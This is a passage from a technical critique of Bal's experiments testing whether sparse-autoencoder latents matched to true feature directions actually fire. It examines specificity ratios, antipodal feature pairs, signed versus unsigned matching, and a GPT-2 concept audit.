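The correlation is good evidence that, in these networks, the SAEs spread their activation over more latents when the toy network represented more features. It isn't evidence that the latents had the right directions, because $F$ depends only on how much each latent is used. If one of Plascencia's SAEs used its 256 latents equally, the measure would be $256/64 = 4$, which is the true ratio, even though the SAE had recovered almost none of the features.

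## Matched directions that never fire

A latent whose decoder direction matches a true direction would add that direction to the reconstruction if it fired. Whether it fires depends on its encoder direction, its bias and the TopK selection, and the cosine similarity measures none of these. Bal therefore tested the matched latents of two TopK SAEs trained on the 22-feature network. One, with $k = 4$, had matched every represented feature. The other, with $k = 13$, had matched few, and Bal treats it as an example of a degraded SAE.

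### Firing, removal and forcing

Feature $i$ is the only feature on in all 500 samples of Bal's firing test. The samples differ only in the strength of that feature, so their hidden vectors all lie on one ray. A latent's score changes linearly along a ray, so most latents will fire on nearly all of the samples or on almost none. The samples are therefore closer to one test repeated many times than to 500 separate tests.

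The removal test also uses samples on which only feature $i$ is active. Bal encodes the hidden vector, sets the matched latent to zero, decodes the remaining latents, and passes the result through the toy network's own output layer. If the latent carries feature $i$, output $i$ should fall and the other outputs should hardly change. The forcing test uses samples on which feature $i$ is off. Bal sets the latent to a fixed value and measures how much output $i$ rises.

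Bal summarises both interventions with a specificity ratio. If $\hat x_j$ is output $j$ before the intervention and $\tilde x_j$ is the same output afterwards, the ratio for removal is

$$S_i = \frac{\text{mean of } (\hat x_i - \tilde x_i)}{\text{mean of } |\hat x_j - \tilde x_j| \text{ over all } j \neq i}.$$

For forcing, the numerator is the rise in output $i$ instead of the drop. A ratio near 1 means the intervention changed output $i$ about as much as it changed a typical other output.

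The ratio depends on the toy network as well as the SAE. In the pentagon with unit lengths and no bias, removing a perfect latent for feature 1 when the feature has value 1 lowers output 1 by 1 and each of the two neighbouring outputs by 0.309, so the ratio is 6.5. With the longer directions and negative bias described earlier, the neighbouring outputs are zero before and after the removal, so the ratio is infinite. Dropped features also raise the ratio. In Bal's network, ten of the 31 other outputs hardly respond to anything, which makes the ratio about 1.5 times what it would be for the represented features alone. The ratio can be used to compare two SAEs on the same network, but a value such as 169 has no general meaning.

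### The two runs

Bal ran the tests once with the original SAEs and again after retraining them with a fully deterministic procedure.

| | First run, $k=4$ | First run, $k=13$ | Rerun, $k=4$ | Rerun, $k=13$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched latents that never fired | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Median ratio, removal | 168.8 | 0 | 133.8 | 68.3 |
| Median ratio, forcing | 149.9 | 21.4 | 37.7 | 16.9 |

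In both runs, most of the matched latents in the SAE with $k = 4$ fired for their features, and removing one mainly affected the corresponding output. But two latents in each run never fired in 500 samples, although their cosines with the true directions were above 0.999.

The two columns for $k = 13$ are hard to compare because they cover different sets of matches. In the first run, Bal counted the best match for each of the 22 represented features, however poor. The rerun counts only the 18 represented features whose match passed the 0.90 threshold. Its medians cover every match above the threshold, including two or three with features that the toy network had dropped. The median removal ratio therefore rose from 0 to 68.3 partly because the rerun left out the poor matches.

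Even the count of 3 silent latents among 18 recovered features depends on the machine. On a Windows build of the same software, Bal counted 19 recovered features, 4 with silent latents. The extra feature had a cosine of 0.924, and its latent was so close to the TopK cut-off that rounding errors determined whether it fired.

### Where the 77% comes from

Bal states in the abstract that up to 77% of the features passing the 0.90 threshold in the degraded SAE were causally inert, meaning that their matched latents never fired for them. The body of the paper doesn't support this, because the 77% is 17 of all 22 matched pairs, including those below the threshold. At $k = 13$ the first-run SAEs recovered 11% of features on average, or two to three of the 22, so most of the 17 silent latents can't have passed the threshold. Bal names only one that did, the match for feature 20, with a cosine of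 0.92.

The 77% therefore mostly reflects latents that point in the wrong direction, which unsurprisingly don't fire for the feature. For recovered features, the best available figures are the rerun's 3 of 18 (17%) in the degraded SAE and 2 of 22 (9%) in the good one.

Bal attributes most of the 17 cases to competition, meaning that other latents scored higher and took all the places in the TopK selection. The firing test can't confirm this, because a latent also doesn't fire if its score is negative. Recording the scores before the selection would distinguish the two causes. Among recovered features in the rerun, Bal attributes only the borderline case on Windows to competition.

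### One latent for two opposite features

All the other silent matches in the rerun involve antipodal pairs. In Bal's network, the true directions of features 1 and 8 have a cosine of $-0.9998$. In the SAE with $k = 4$, latent 78 is the best match for both features. Its decoder direction points along $w_1$, so it matches feature 8 with the opposite sign and an absolute cosine of 0.9997.

When feature 1 is on alone, latent 78 fires on every sample, and removing it gives a ratio of 535. When feature 8 is on alone, the hidden vector points the other way, so the latent's score is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. Removing the latent then has no effect because it was already off. Features 0 and 5 share latent 22 in the same way.

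Bal then forced latent 78 to a negative value, and the toy network's output for feature 8 rose with a ratio of 310. Bal therefore calls latent 78 "read-inert" for feature 8, because observing the latent never reveals the feature, but not "write-inert", because changing the latent's value changes the feature's output. Every antipodal match in the two SAEs behaved the same way.

However, the forcing result adds little to what we know from the cosine. Setting the latent to $-v$ adds $-v\,d_{78}$ to the hidden layer, and $-d_{78}$ is almost exactly the direction of $w_8$. Any vector in that direction would raise output 8, even one that didn't come from an SAE. The encoder can never produce a negative activation, so the test is not evidence of how the SAE itself represents feature 8.

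Bal had already encountered the sign problem in the first version of the forcing test, which always pushed latents in the positive direction. A check on a latent with the opposite alignment returned an effect of exactly zero. Bal corrected the intervention to use the sign of the match, but the matching still does not use the sign.

### A second latent that the matching may have missed

Bal concludes that the SAE "learned one atom per shared axis" and that no better SAE could fix the problem. But unsigned matching would give the same result if the SAE had learned two latents, one for each direction along the axis.

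If $w_8 = -w_1$ exactly, every latent has the same absolute cosine with feature 8 as with feature 1, so both features get the same best match, however many latents lie along the line. At least one of the two matches must then have the wrong sign. In Bal's network the two directions are about 1.1 degrees from exactly opposite, so the features can have separate matches, but only if the latents are accurate to about that angle. A latent with a cosine of $+0.999$ with $w_8$ would match feature 8 closely and fire for it, but latent 78 would still be the best match because its absolute cosine is higher, at 0.9997.

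Bal doesn't rule this out. The paper doesn't report the best signed match for feature 8 or which latents fire when the feature is on. The removal test already computes the network's output for feature 8 before the intervention. If this output is close to correct, other latents must be reconstructing the feature.

One pair in Bal's results suggests that the SAE can learn a separate latent for each of two antipodal features. Features 2 and 4 are also antipodal, and in the SAE with $k = 13$ they shared a latent that was silent for one of them. In the SAE with $k = 4$, all 22 features had matched latents, and only those for features 5 and 8 were silent. The matched latents for features 2 and 4 therefore both fired, most likely because each feature had its own. Bal counts "five antipodal pairs" across the two SAEs, but two pairs appear in both, so there are only three different pairs.

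Theory also favours two latents. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies the best possible non-negative code with an L1 penalty, ignoring the limits of a one-layer encoder. When the penalty is small, the number of latents needed is the number of rays from the best offset that together pass through all the data. For data on a single line, the best offset is the median. An ordinary sparse feature is zero more than half the time, so the median is at one end of its range and one latent is enough. An antipodal pair at $p = 0.05$ is zero on about 90% of samples, so its median is also zero, but it has data on both sides of zero and the best code uses two latents.

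Dorrell also trained a 30-latent dictionary on cross-shaped data, which two antipodal pairs at right angles produce. Only four latents stayed active, one for each arm. The SAEs in *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* likewise learned directions in opposite pairs, although the pairs often lay along the wrong lines. The theorem for very sparse features in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* also covers antipodal pairs, and its best solution has one latent per feature.

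These results describe the best solution, which training could still miss. *AbsTopK* (2025) notes that a non-negative code can either split a two-sided concept into two directions or lose one side entirely. If the SAE lost a side here, it would fail on most samples where feature 8 fires, unless other latents could make up for it. Bal's extra training objective for silent latents should correct this kind of error, so we think a matching error is the more likely explanation, at least for the SAE with $k = 4$.

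### Antipodal latents in language models

SAEs trained on language models do learn both ends of some lines. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense latents, which they define as latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They gave each latent $i$ an antipodality score,

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j).$$

A latent's score approaches 1 when another latent's encoder and decoder directions are both nearly opposite to its own. Almost identical latents would also score close to 1, but the researchers checked for duplicates and found none. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for SAEs on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and for both TopK and JumpReLU designs.

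The pairs seem to reflect a property of the activations. When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents and trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned almost no dense latents. Removing a subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary latents did not have this effect.

A dense pair differs somewhat from an antipodal pair in a toy network. Its line is used on a large share of tokens, so covering both ends reduces the SAE's loss more. The line may also carry one two-sided variable instead of two separate features. In one pair, the combined activation closely followed the model's uncertainty about the next token. Still, the result shows that an SAE with a ReLU-like encoder can keep two latents on one line. The antipodality score doesn't require the true directions, so Bal could compute it for latent 78. A value near 1 would reveal a partner for feature 8.

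### What signed matching would show

Latent 78 has a cosine of $-0.9997$ with $w_8$, so under signed matching it could no longer count as the match for feature 8.

If the SAE has another latent close to $w_8$, signed matching will find it, and the firing test would probably show that this latent works. In that case, the SAE did recover feature 8, and the silent match was a scoring error. If there is no such latent, the best signed cosine will probably fall below 0.90, and feature 8 will count as missed. If feature 5 is also missed, the SAE with $k = 4$ recovered 20 of the 22 features (91%) instead of all of them.

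In both cases the antipodal silent matches disappear from the list of recovered features. Bal's claim that good SAEs inevitably contain near-perfect matches that never fire therefore depends on ignoring the sign. Signed matching would also roughly halve the share of features that random decoder directions match by chance, from about 11% to 6% for 128 latents in eight dimensions.

Bal lets two features share a match because forcing each feature to have a different latent would hide cases in which one latent serves both. Signed matching keeps this advantage because it still matches each feature to its best latent, even if another feature has the same match.

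### The same tests on GPT-2

Bal also ran the tests on a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The SAE has 24,576 latents, according to Moghadasi and Ghaderi in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). The model's true directions are not known, so Bal chose 83 concepts, such as beekeeping and cartography, and wrote eight prompts about each concept and eight that were not. Bal then averaged the final-token activations for each set of eight and used the difference between the two averages as the concept's direction.

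Bal lowered the threshold for a match from 0.90 to 0.50 because these directions are only estimates. Seven of the 83 concepts passed, and the matched latent never fired for one of them. Bal reports this as 14%, but with seven cases the 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 58%. The median specificity ratios were low, at 1.63 for removal and 2.23 for forcing, and both intervals included 1.

The one latent that didn't fire is weak evidence of a real failure. Eight prompts are far fewer than 500 samples, and a latent for beekeeping might fire on the word "hive" but not on the last token of the sentence. Bal also doesn't report whether the match had a negative sign. If it did, the explanation could be the same as for latent 78.

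In the audit, a few latents were also the nearest match for many unrelated concepts. One latent was the best match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The cosines ranged from 0.30 to 0.70 in absolute value, and some were positive and others negative. Bal suggests that the SAE may have too few separate directions for these concepts, but accepts that errors in the estimated directions could be the cause.

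The second explanation probably accounts for at least some of the collisions. An average over eight prompts is noisy, and the noise is largest along the directions in which the activations vary most. A latent along such a direction would match many concepts by accident, with either sign. Dense latents are natural candidates. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, 2025) reports that dense latents align with the main directions of variance, though Sun and colleagues found this clearly for only one pair. Splitting each concept's prompts in half and comparing the directions estimated from the two halves would show how much of each estimate is noise.

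### What each check establishes

| Check | What a pass establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned cosine | The decoder direction lies on the feature's line | Which end it points to, and whether the latent fires |
| Signed cosine | The latent adds the feature's direction whenever it fires | Whether it fires for the feature |
| Firing with the feature alone | The encoder responds to the feature | Whether it also responds to other features |
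| Removal with the feature alone | The reconstructed output for the feature depends on this latent | Whether this holds when other features are on |
| Forcing with the feature off | The toy network reads the decoder direction as the feature | Whether the SAE ever activates the latent |

Monitoring a feature requires the firing and removal tests, while changing the network's output requires the forcing test. But a latent can pass all of these and still be a poor detector, because none of them covers cases where the feature is off. For example, when the two features are 60 degrees apart, a latent whose encoder and decoder directions both equal $w_1$ fires whenever feature 1 is on alone, and removing or forcing it changes output 1 more than output 2. But it also fires at half strength whenever feature 2 is on alone.

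Testing the SAE on one feature at a time can also hide missed detections. The parent latent in the absorption experiments of Chanin and colleagues would pass the firing test, because it fails to fire only when the child feature is also present. To catch both kinds of error, an experimenter has to run the SAE on ordinary samples and compare $f_i > 0$ with $x_i > 0$ on each one. This gives the share of the feature's appearances that the latent misses and the share of the latent's firings that are false. Bal's code already generates such samples to train the SAE, and the true $x_i$ is known for each one.
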